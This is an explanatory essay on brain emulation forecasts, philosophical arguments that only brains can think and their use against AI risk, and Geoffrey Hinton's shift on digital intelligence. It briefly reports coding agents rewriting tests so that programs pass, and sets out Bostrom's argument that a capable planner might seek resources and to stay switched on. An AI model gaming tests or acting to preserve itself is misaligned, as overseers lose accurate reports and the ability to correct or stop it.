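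Schulman applied this to a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Pylyshyn thought it would be astonishing if the person went on talking normally but stopped meaning anything. Schulman replied that the thought experiment assumes a neuron has a fixed list of outputs for its inputs. No designer can supply such a list, so researchers would have to infer it from observation and could never be sure it was complete. If a neuron does more than the chip that replaces it, the operation would slowly kill the patient. Small errors might also build up, as they do in a computer whose processor makes regular mistakes.

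Schulman identified a real risk, but Sandberg and Bostrom had already described it when they made scale separation a condition of success, and he did not show that the brain fails to meet that condition. Brains also tolerate errors much better than processors do. People remain the same person after losing neurons, running a fever or drinking coffee. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that a model would be good enough if its errors were smaller than the brain's own random noise. Schulman replied in a later post for The New Atlantis that nobody knows which details are noise and which are essential. He called the possibility of simulating a mind an open question, and it is still open.

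He had a separate argument about designed AI. He wrote that researchers had failed to describe the mind as a procedure, and that the longer they kept failing, the more confident everyone should be that it can't be done. That was a reasonable inference in 2009. Since then, language models have acquired many of the abilities he had in mind, although nobody wrote their procedures by hand. The objection to copying does not apply to these models because they are not copies of a brain.

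### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, gave the most famous date for simulating a human brain. His Blue Brain Project had simulated parts of a rat's brain. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", and that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to give a talk, the BBC's Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. Markram wanted the model mainly for research on mental illness, but a simulated brain that could give a TED talk would also have been human-level AI, or close to it.

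Four months later IBM's Dharmendra Modha, who went on to build TrueNorth, announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to IBM. Schulman pointed out that IBM could have made the simulation "human-scale" by simplifying its model neurons further and using the spare computing power to add more of them, without making it any more like a human. Neuron counts in such announcements are therefore of little use without a description of each neuron.

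In 2013 the European Union made Markram's plan the centre of the Human Brain Project, and he again said that the human brain could be simulated at the level of cells within a decade. The project's funders promised €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, and involved around 500 scientists. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues cut much of the research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the following February the board replaced the three with a larger committee.

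The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a map of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Its researchers also built simplified models of individual patients' brains and ran a trial with 356 people to test whether these help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. EBRAINS, the project's own successor, says in *Independent expert report* that an independent review praised these and other results. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part in the project, was less impressed, saying he saw only "bits of the brain."

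Markram's prediction failed twice, in 2019 and in 2023. The quarrels and the missing €400 million can't have helped, but even a well-run, fully funded project would have failed, because nobody had the wiring diagram of a human brain to put into the computer, or any practical way to get one.

The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubted that the project would have been funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the ten-year promise is better evidence of what funders wanted to hear than of what neuroscientists expected, since many neuroscientists had called it far-fetched from the start.

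### Hanson's order of arrival

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by emulated people, or "ems". Its scenario requires emulation to arrive before conventional AI, but not on any particular date. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that ems would take about a century, the same figure he gave IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that they would still come first even if they took many centuries.

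He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way, which gives his estimate of two to four centuries if the pace stays constant. Emulation, by contrast, seemed to need only better scanners, better models of cells and faster computers, and all three were improving steadily.

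Hanson also distrusted impressive demonstrations. As a physics student in 1983, he read about new AI programs, concluded that human-level AI must be near and left for Silicon Valley, where he worked on AI for nine years. He later decided that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. When the language model GPT-3 was in the news, he still gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" (*When will computers be smarter than humans?*). He thought emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach that level first.

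This affected his view of AI risk. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he thought AI was at least a century away, too far off for building a field of safety research to be useful.

His method had two weaknesses. It assumed a constant pace of progress, and the blog Bayesian Investor counted among the book's weakest claims its statement that AI progress had not been accelerating. It also assumed that each subfield would progress separately. Translation, summarizing, programming and answering questions had been separate specialities with their own methods, but then a single language model improved all of them at once, which researchers reporting on their own subfields had no reason to expect.

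Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argued that the book would remain relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of the world's income soon after they appeared, with other machines and people earning the rest. That may be so, but in arguing this he gives up the claim that emulation has to come first.

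### What researchers could copy by 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent survey of the field. It counts a model as an emulation only if the model reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its output, and as whole-brain only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The table summarises the report's findings for five species, with rounded neuron counts.

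| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | Some basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 in the brain | Whole adult brain | Responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
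| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Very simplified activity, as a test of computers |

Work on the worm C. elegans suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of its 302 neurons. The diagram omits the strength of each connection and the effects of the many chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Researchers have to record the living animal to find these, and they have managed to record only about half of its neurons at once.

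The boldest claim came in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body and its chief executive announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The model consists of the brain's wiring diagram, connection strengths taken from the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple leaky spiking neuron that neuromorphic chips also use. Andregg reported 91 per cent accuracy in behaviour and found it "crazy that this worked". Reproducing so much with so little detail is impressive, but the model has no learning and no hormones or similar signals, so it is a long way from a complete fly. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

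Two weeks later, another group showed that a walking virtual fly can be misleading. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how they controlled a simulated fly's body with a network based on the worm's wiring. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. The deep-learning methods that joined brain to body must have made the fly walk. To show that its own fly is different, Eon would need to test whether altering particular neurons changes the fly's behaviour in the right way.

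Researchers have mapped about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The largest detailed simulation, reported by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues in November 2025, models the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions (Dueweke, 2025). It tracks voltages and ion flows in many compartments of each neuron, which is roughly level 5 of the 2008 roadmap. The team simulated the cortex at rest and built the model from databases of typical cells and connections, not a scan of one animal, so it has no particular mouse's memories to reproduce. According to Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, each second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

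Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, nearly 40,000 times as many as this model. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses, and if the simulation used all of Fugaku's capacity, these figures imply that simulating a human brain at normal speed would take roughly 1.2 million Fugakus. Together, those machines could perform around 5 × 10²³ operations per second, about fifty times the roadmap's estimate for level 5. Better software could close part of that gap.

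A lack of brain data is still a bigger obstacle than computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern graphics chip already does arithmetic fast enough to simulate a simplified mouse brain, though it has too little memory to hold one. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

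### Why designed AI came first

The claim that only a copy of a brain would have human abilities has failed for every ability that language models now share with people, including conversation, programming and mathematical proof, since these models are not copies of anyone's brain. The much narrower claim that reproducing a particular person takes a copy of that person's brain has not been refuted. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

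Hanson's claim that emulation would come before designed AI is not formally settled, since people still disagree about whether AI has reached human level. But designed AI has proved famous conjectures, while no one has yet emulated a worm. For emulation to come first now, AI progress would have to stall just short of human level for decades. Markram's predicted date for emulation was wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom's mid-century estimate is still open, though it depends on scanning and neuroscience catching up with computer hardware. Hanson's estimate of a century for emulation is also still open, but his estimate of two to four centuries for designed AI looks badly wrong.

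The diary example also helps explain why designing AI was quicker than copying a brain. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, so many different mechanisms could produce the same text. This is a serious problem for recreating the writer, but it makes it easier to build a machine that writes, because training only has to find one mechanism that works, and it can be one that suits graphics chips.

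Data about human behaviour was also much easier to get than data about the brain's wiring. People had already put trillions of words online, while researchers would have to scan a brain slice by slice. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, over 30 million times as much. Even if software compressed the scan by a factor of 128, the best result they cite, it would still be about 250,000 times larger than the text.

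Text also lets a program easily test the model at every step of training, by comparing its guess at the next token with what the person wrote. Most of an emulated brain can't be tested this way, because nobody has recorded what each neuron should be doing.

Half-finished AI was also useful. A mediocre translator or chatbot attracts customers, whose money pays for a better one, while a tenth of an emulated brain mainly interests neuroscientists. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that scanning whole brains had few commercial uses to drive it, and they listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulating brains. Those people increasingly depend on designed AI, because mapping a neuron has become cheaper largely through neural networks that trace the fibres in the images.

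## The argument that only living brains can think, and its use against AI risk

A perfect emulation of a person would talk, plan and solve problems as that person did, but the American philosopher John Searle argued that it would understand nothing if it only ran a program. He first made this argument in 1980, and in 2014 he used it to claim that nobody need fear superintelligent machines. Other writers have played down the danger with related arguments about what brains are.

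### The Chinese room

By the late 1970s some AI researchers were claiming that computers understood some everyday language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle set out to refute these claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

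He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rule book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what any of them mean. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. The argument has four steps:

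1. A program handles symbols only by their form.
2. A mind has contents. For example, a thought about rain is about rain.
3. Handling symbols by their form is never enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that the man would then be running a second mind whose thoughts he cannot report. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

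Searle thought that brains understand because of their biology, and that a program cannot reproduce this, just as a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza. In a passage quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), he said that computer models helped engineers design an artificial heart, but that only a device that really pumps blood has the heart's causal powers. He did not insist on living tissue, and course notes from MIT quote his conclusion that only brains, and machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", can think. But he left it to science to find out which powers those are, so an engineer could not tell from his work whether a given chip has them.

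Searle's Chinese room thought experiment puts no limit on what a machine can do, because Searle stipulated that the man in the room gives answers as good as a native speaker's. A chatbot that converses perfectly fits that assumption, so it cannot refute him, and the thought experiment gives no grounds for predicting that a chatbot will fail.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle turned to AI risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know", which The New York Review of Books published in October 2014. He reviewed the philosopher Luciano Floridi's book about information and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity.

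Searle argued that computation by machines, like money, exists only because people treat certain things in a certain way, whereas mountains exist whatever anyone thinks of them. In his view, the electrical states of a chip count as a calculation only because conscious people interpret them as one. He therefore denied that the computer Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He argued that Kasparov had to be aware of the game, and of things like a threat to his queen, while Deep Blue was aware of nothing.

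The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quoted the review at length in its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). As quoted there, Searle found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight. But he argued that a superintelligence that set out by itself to destroy humanity would need a real motive, which a machine without consciousness cannot have. He concluded that the prospect of computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" is "not a real danger".

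The review made at least some people wonder whether their worries about AI were unfounded. Effective altruism is a movement that spends heavily on AI safety, and *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 post on a forum for effective altruists, asked whether many of them were wasting their time and energy if Searle was right.

### The missing premise

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014). He wrote that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. Hibbard also worried that machines that act to win people's approval could do so by altering the people.

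Searle's reasoning needs a premise that he did not state. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives.
2. A system with no real beliefs, desires or motives cannot cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. (This is the missing premise.)
3. Therefore computers cannot cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

As it stands, the missing premise is false. MIRI used the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code made millions of unintended trading decisions in 45 minutes. This harm occurred even though the code had no desires and nobody at the firm wanted the result.

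A defender could say that this was a disaster for one company, and that a disaster for humanity would take planning. The machine would have to find ways around obstacles, including people trying to stop it, and perhaps only a system with real desires can do that. But Deep Blue had no desire to win at chess, and it still found moves that beat Kasparov while he tried to stop it. As MIRI pointed out, someone whose life depended on beating Deep Blue would care how good its moves were, not whether it was literally playing chess.

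If real desires affect what a system does, Searle needed to name something that a machine without them can't do. The Chinese room is not an example, because its answers are perfect. If real desires don't affect what a system does, a machine without them can be just as dangerous as one that has them.

Bostrom had anticipated the objection in a footnote, where he wrote that whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to the concerns of his book. MIRI noted that Searle never mentioned this passage. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, but wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem was what the modern environment is gradually enabling these systems to achieve. Someone can therefore accept Searle's view of machine minds and still reject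 his conclusion about danger.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares many of Bostrom's worries, explained how harm can arise without malice. If a program controls many variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes because the goal doesn't limit them. For example, a program that controls a building's heating and ventilation, and aims only to keep the rooms at 20 degrees as cheaply as possible, might shut the air vents completely in winter because whoever wrote the goal forgot to include fresh air for the people inside.

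### Danger that comes only through users

A better defence of Searle starts from the point that machines have only the aims people give them. According to the political theorist Peter Levine's summary of the review, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, computers have no will and endanger people only through misuse, as fire and nuclear reactions do. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he quotes with approval the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that a machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it".

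Much of this is true. A language model does nothing until someone runs it and gives it a task, and a criminal who uses one to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud. The defence also draws attention to the people who build and sell these systems, and laws can have some effect on them.

But a user who supplies the aim usually leaves the machine to work out the steps. Coding agents that were supposed to make a program pass its tests have sometimes rewritten the tests. These agents had no aim beyond the one their users gave them, yet the users still got something they didn't want. As machines carry out longer tasks with less supervision, they choose more of these steps. Levine's comparison with fire can also support concern about AI risk, because a campfire lit without misuse or ill intent can still spread to the forest and keep burning long after the camper wants it out.

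"Only through users" is not reassuring if it includes accidents like these. Safety then depends on whether people can describe what they want precisely enough and stop a machine that is doing something else, which depends on how capable the machine is. Bostrom argued that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner might seek them whatever its task. He may have been wrong about how far real systems will go in seeking them, and a flaw in Searle's reasoning is not evidence that catastrophe is likely. But anyone who disagrees with Bostrom has to argue about how such systems would behave.

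Anyone who dismisses the danger because of what computers are made of, or how they work, therefore needs to show that computers will lack some dangerous ability. Kevin Kelly, and later Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, did make claims about ability.

### Kevin Kelly and wet tissue

Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, published an essay there against fears of a superhuman AI (Kelly 2017). Any universal computer can imitate any other, he wrote, but only with unlimited time and memory. In practice, he argued, two very different machines cannot do the same thinking at the same speed, so the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on "very human-like wet tissue". He added that growing such tissue would be enormously expensive, and that it is easier to make a human being, which takes nine months.

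Kelly was right that speed matters, as Turing had acknowledged, but his conclusion does not follow. A different substrate is a problem only if it is too slow for the job. A modern laptop has quite different circuits from the game consoles of the 1990s, but it is so much faster that it runs their games at full speed. Digital chips such as IBM's NorthPole already produce text much faster than people do.

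He expected minds on silicon to be alien and to exceed people in many respects. His claim about wet tissue therefore concerns the style of a machine's thinking rather than its ability, and he gave no way to measure how human-like a style is.

His predictions about ability came from a separate argument about engineering trade-offs. He argued that a machine that tried to do everything would do nothing very well, so he expected hundreds of specialized kinds of AI, none of them general-purpose. He also wrote that AIs were not even getting twice as smart every ten years. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post in reply, argued that the trade-offs that limit human brains need not limit machines. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts, while a data centre can take up several fields and use as much power as a city.

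Kelly was more cautious than Searle about risk. He put the chance of a takeover by superhuman AI above zero, compared it to an asteroid strike, and supported work on making AI friendly, but he didn't want such a remote possibility to guide policy. He also described machine minds as thinking in unfamiliar ways, which gives some reason to worry more than he did, because people will find such minds harder to predict.

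### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) deliberately went further than Searle, who had allowed that a computer might converse perfectly without understanding. They denied that a computer could ever converse as people do. Since they thought general intelligence requires this ability, they concluded that no computer could have general intelligence.

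They gave three reasons. No known kind of mathematical model fits human dialogue, because a speaker may suddenly return to something from much earlier or change the conversation's purpose. Dialogue also varies so much that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine can't learn it from the words alone. As evidence they cited GPT-2, an early language model, which correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of questions such as which US state is the largest by land area.

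Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* appeared in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) announced that AI would not surpass human intelligence by 2025 or at any other time. Smith said overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The publisher's page for the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) describes the core argument as unchanged.

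Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) sets out the argument that only living brains can think. To build general AI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That system is complex in the technical sense that, unlike clockwork, it changes as it runs, depends on its distant past and has no fixed boundary with its surroundings. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially, so no computer can emulate them.

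Landgrebe and Smith give the most exact version of their argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). It depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over many cases matches what happens to one case over a long time. They illustrate the idea with a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability, in every round. Averaged over a great many players, money grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $150 and then $90. Over a long game, a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is also non-ergodic, in a far less regular way.

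They say this undermines machine learning. Training makes a model f fit n examples by reducing its average error:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer to the input xᵢ is from the correct answer yᵢ. The average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, a small training error doesn't guarantee a small error in the next situation.

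They say that the obstacle is the lack of adequate models and that a faster or different computer would not help, so their claim is not strictly about hardware. In 2019 they wrote that a being without human DNA or neurons might still evolve the ability to converse. But they conclude, like people who think AI needs a special substrate, that no digital computer will match a human being.

The argument has two large gaps. It moves from "nothing guarantees that the model will work" to "the model will not work", but people also face new situations with no guarantee and often succeed. It also assumes that general AI must emulate the system that produces human intelligence, although language models have gained many human abilities without emulating it.

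Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope with an unpredictable world, and they call this ability intelligence. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs part of their argument this way: people cope, a computer could cope only by adequately modelling complex systems, and so brains are not computers. They have rejected this reconstruction, but it exposes a difficulty for them. Nobody has a complete model of the weather, the economy or their own family, yet people cope, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why a machine would need one.

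### The abilities they ruled out, and AI in 2026

Unlike Searle, these writers named things that machines would not do. The table compares their claims with the systems of late 2026.

| Author | What computers would not do | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Do many different kinds of thinking very well in one system | They do, though specialized programs are still best at some tasks, such as chess |
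| Landgrebe and Smith | Converse without most people soon noticing that they are machines | They do, in typed conversation |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Cope with material absent from their training | They do, in mathematics and unfamiliar games |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Acquire the practical intelligence behind everyday human behaviour | Unsettled |

The claim about conversation failed first. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute typed conversations. When told to play a particular character, the language model GPT-4.5 was taken for the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith had predicted that most people would quickly sense something was wrong, but the judges did not. They can still fairly say that five minutes of typing is not human dialogue "in its full generality", which includes gestures,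 tone of voice and well-judged pauses.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer such evidence by attacking the tests. They cite OpenAI's audit of a popular programming benchmark, in which 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems examined had serious flaws, and leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder benchmark with private code when it was released in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the harder problems caused part of the drop, and that a flawed test cannot show that an ability is missing.

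Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with new material will expose machines, which "will not be able to cope" with sequences of words absent from their training. The mathematical results of 2026 directly test this prediction. No model could have memorized the new 3-SAT algorithm, because nobody had found it before. They could reply that the proof combines familiar steps in a new order, but so do most human proofs. If new combinations don't count as new material, it is hard to say what a machine is supposed to be unable to handle.

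Their claim about practical intelligence has held up better. They have said that nobody will engineer a machine that can look after young children in a playground, and no parent would yet trust a robot to do so. They attribute this to a lack of training data, since people act on skills they cannot put into words. That obstacle may last, or it may be overcome by collecting enough recordings of people and robots at work, which engineers are now trying to do.

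### Why the complexity argument offers little comfort

Landgrebe and Smith present their conclusion as a reason not to fear AI, and in their 2026 paper they dismiss the idea that "evil, hyperintelligent AI systems" will switch off mankind. But in the same paper they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can happen when companies deploy code written by AI. If a program's poor judgement can take down a large company's services, lacking human-level intelligence does not make it safe.

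The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggested that the book's argument might show that AI alignment, rather than AI itself, is impossible. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people want. Engineers often build things they do not fully understand, so complexity need not stop them from building an intelligent machine, but it could stop them from proving that the machine is safe. The argument about ergodicity supports the same conclusion. If good performance in training guarantees nothing about new situations, then neither does good behaviour in a safety test, as many researchers who fear AI also argue.

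### Anil Seth and Romain Brette

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes one of the most careful current arguments that brains differ from computers. He suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, and in particular on how living cells constantly maintain themselves. If he is right, a digital computer will probably never feel anything, however well it performs. Seth treats intelligence as a separate matter, so a machine that outdid people at every task would not contradict him.

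The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the common description of the brain as a computer that processes coded information. An experimenter who says that a neuron's spikes encode the colour of a light can see both the spikes and the light. The rest of the brain receives only the spikes, so it cannot use the code as the experimenter does. If Brette is right, neuroscientists need a different theory of the brain, and estimates of how many calculations it performs may not measure anything real. Even then, it would not follow that a machine built on other principles must lack any particular ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also came to think that digital computers differ fundamentally from brains, and the difference made him more afraid of AI.

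## Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind about digital computers

Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with two of his students in 2012, had worked on neural networks for about fifty years when he decided, around the beginning of 2023, that digital computers might learn better than brains do. Within months he had shortened his timeline for human-level AI, left Google and begun to warn the public that AI might wipe out humanity. He has often explained his reasons, and journalists recorded some of his earlier forecasts, so his case is unusually good evidence of how an expert's view of hardware can affect his timeline and judgement of risk.

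### What he believed before 2023

Hinton took a degree in psychology and came to neural networks because he wanted to know how the brain learns. According to TIME, he had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he and others were building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. This was a claim about where progress would come from, and it did not imply that digital machines could never match people.

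He also thought human-level AI was a long way off. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected it "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). After he changed his mind, he gave two different accounts of his old view. In March 2023 he said he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now expected it in "20 years or less", according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. In May he told The New York Times that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The 2015 remark is better evidence of his old view than either account, because he made it before he changed his mind.

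Hinton said something very different in April 2022 on *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, a podcast from GV, Google's venture-capital arm. Asked whether AI was close, he said he had always believed it would arrive in about five years. When a host pointed out that it is always five years away, Hinton, who was 74, joked that this time he only had five years. He said more seriously that he was wary of predicting anything beyond about five years. His talk of decades was probably an impression rather than a calculated estimate.

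In the same conversation he said that deep learning had not hit any roadblocks, but he also expected "radically new kinds of hardware". One reason was that he thought the brain stores short-term memories in "fast weights", changes to its synapses that soon fade. Graphics chips save time by reusing each weight across many examples, which they cannot do if every example has its own fast weights. Hinton estimated that this would make them about ten times slower, and concluded that fast weights would not be practical until there were chips that use each weight where it is stored.

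Transformers already avoided this problem by keeping a record of the text so far and looking up the relevant parts, which graphics chips do well. Hinton acknowledged that a fast-weight memory he had helped design in 2016 was a very simple version of the same method.

### Mortal computation

In December 2022, Hinton proposed a new kind of computer in a paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method, and in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He calls ordinary computers "immortal" because their programs and weights can outlast the hardware. If one machine breaks, another can run the same weights and give the same answers. This requires chips that behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and energy to keep digital signals clean.

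Hinton suggested giving this up for machines that learn. Cheap analog chips would use far less power, as Carver Mead had argued, but no two would be quite alike. Each network would learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip, so its weights would be useless on any other. When the chip failed, what the network had learned would be lost, so Hinton called this "mortal computation". He thought people might eventually grow such chips instead of manufacturing them.

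Backpropagation does not suit these chips. Calculating how a weight affects the error requires an exact model of how every unit between that weight and the output responds, and nobody has such a model for a chip full of irregular parts. The forward-forward algorithm instead makes two forward passes through the network, one with real data and one with "negative" data, such as artificial examples. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond more strongly to the real data and less strongly to the negative data, so no error signal has to travel back through the other layers.

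Hinton gave the example of a toaster that could discuss bread with its owner. In 2022 he said this would take a chip that cost $2, ran on a few watts and had abilities like those of the language model GPT-3, and that current hardware would never provide one. Digital chips have since met part of that description. In 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a language model that performed about as well as GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, and was small enough to run on a phone. A phone's processor uses a few watts but costs far more than $2.

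Mortal computers would also be slow to train. In an interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures, Hinton said that anyone who wanted a billion of them to do something would have to train each one separately, like "a billion toddlers". An old machine could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs. He thought this might be acceptable, because mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

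### The argument that reversed his view

TIME dates Hinton's "slow eureka moment" to February 2023, when he realized that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already". He had known for years that digital models could be copied, but he came to think copying mattered more than he had assumed.

Suppose N computers run copies of one network, all with the same weights w. Each computer reads different data and works out the change to the weights, Δᵢ, that would improve its own answers. The computers then exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average:

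new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)/N

After copies of a digital neural network share what they have learned, they are still identical, and each has learned from all the data. This works because each weight does the same job in every copy. The connections in two brains don't match this way, so a person has to put what she knows into words, and her listener has to adjust his own synapses until he understands. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". He adds that digital computers can use backpropagation, which works much better in large networks than any method yet found for analog hardware.

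Hinton also compared the number of connections, putting the human brain at about 100 trillion and the biggest chatbots at 1 trillion, according to Fortune (2023). Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten times as many for the brain, which would make the difference larger. Yet in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton saying that the models know a thousand times as much as a person. Hinton told The New York Times that what goes on in these systems might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

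### How much faster copies can share knowledge

In a January 2026 lecture summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton estimated that a sentence conveys about 100 bits of information, while two digital copies can share a billion bits. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits. That is about ten million times as much information as a sentence conveys by the first figure, and ten billion times as much by the second.

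Someone who speaks a sentence every five seconds conveys 20 bits a second. At that rate, a billion bits would take about 19 months of continuous talking, and a trillion would take nearly 1,600 years. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second could send the trillion in two and a half seconds, 20 billion times faster than speech.

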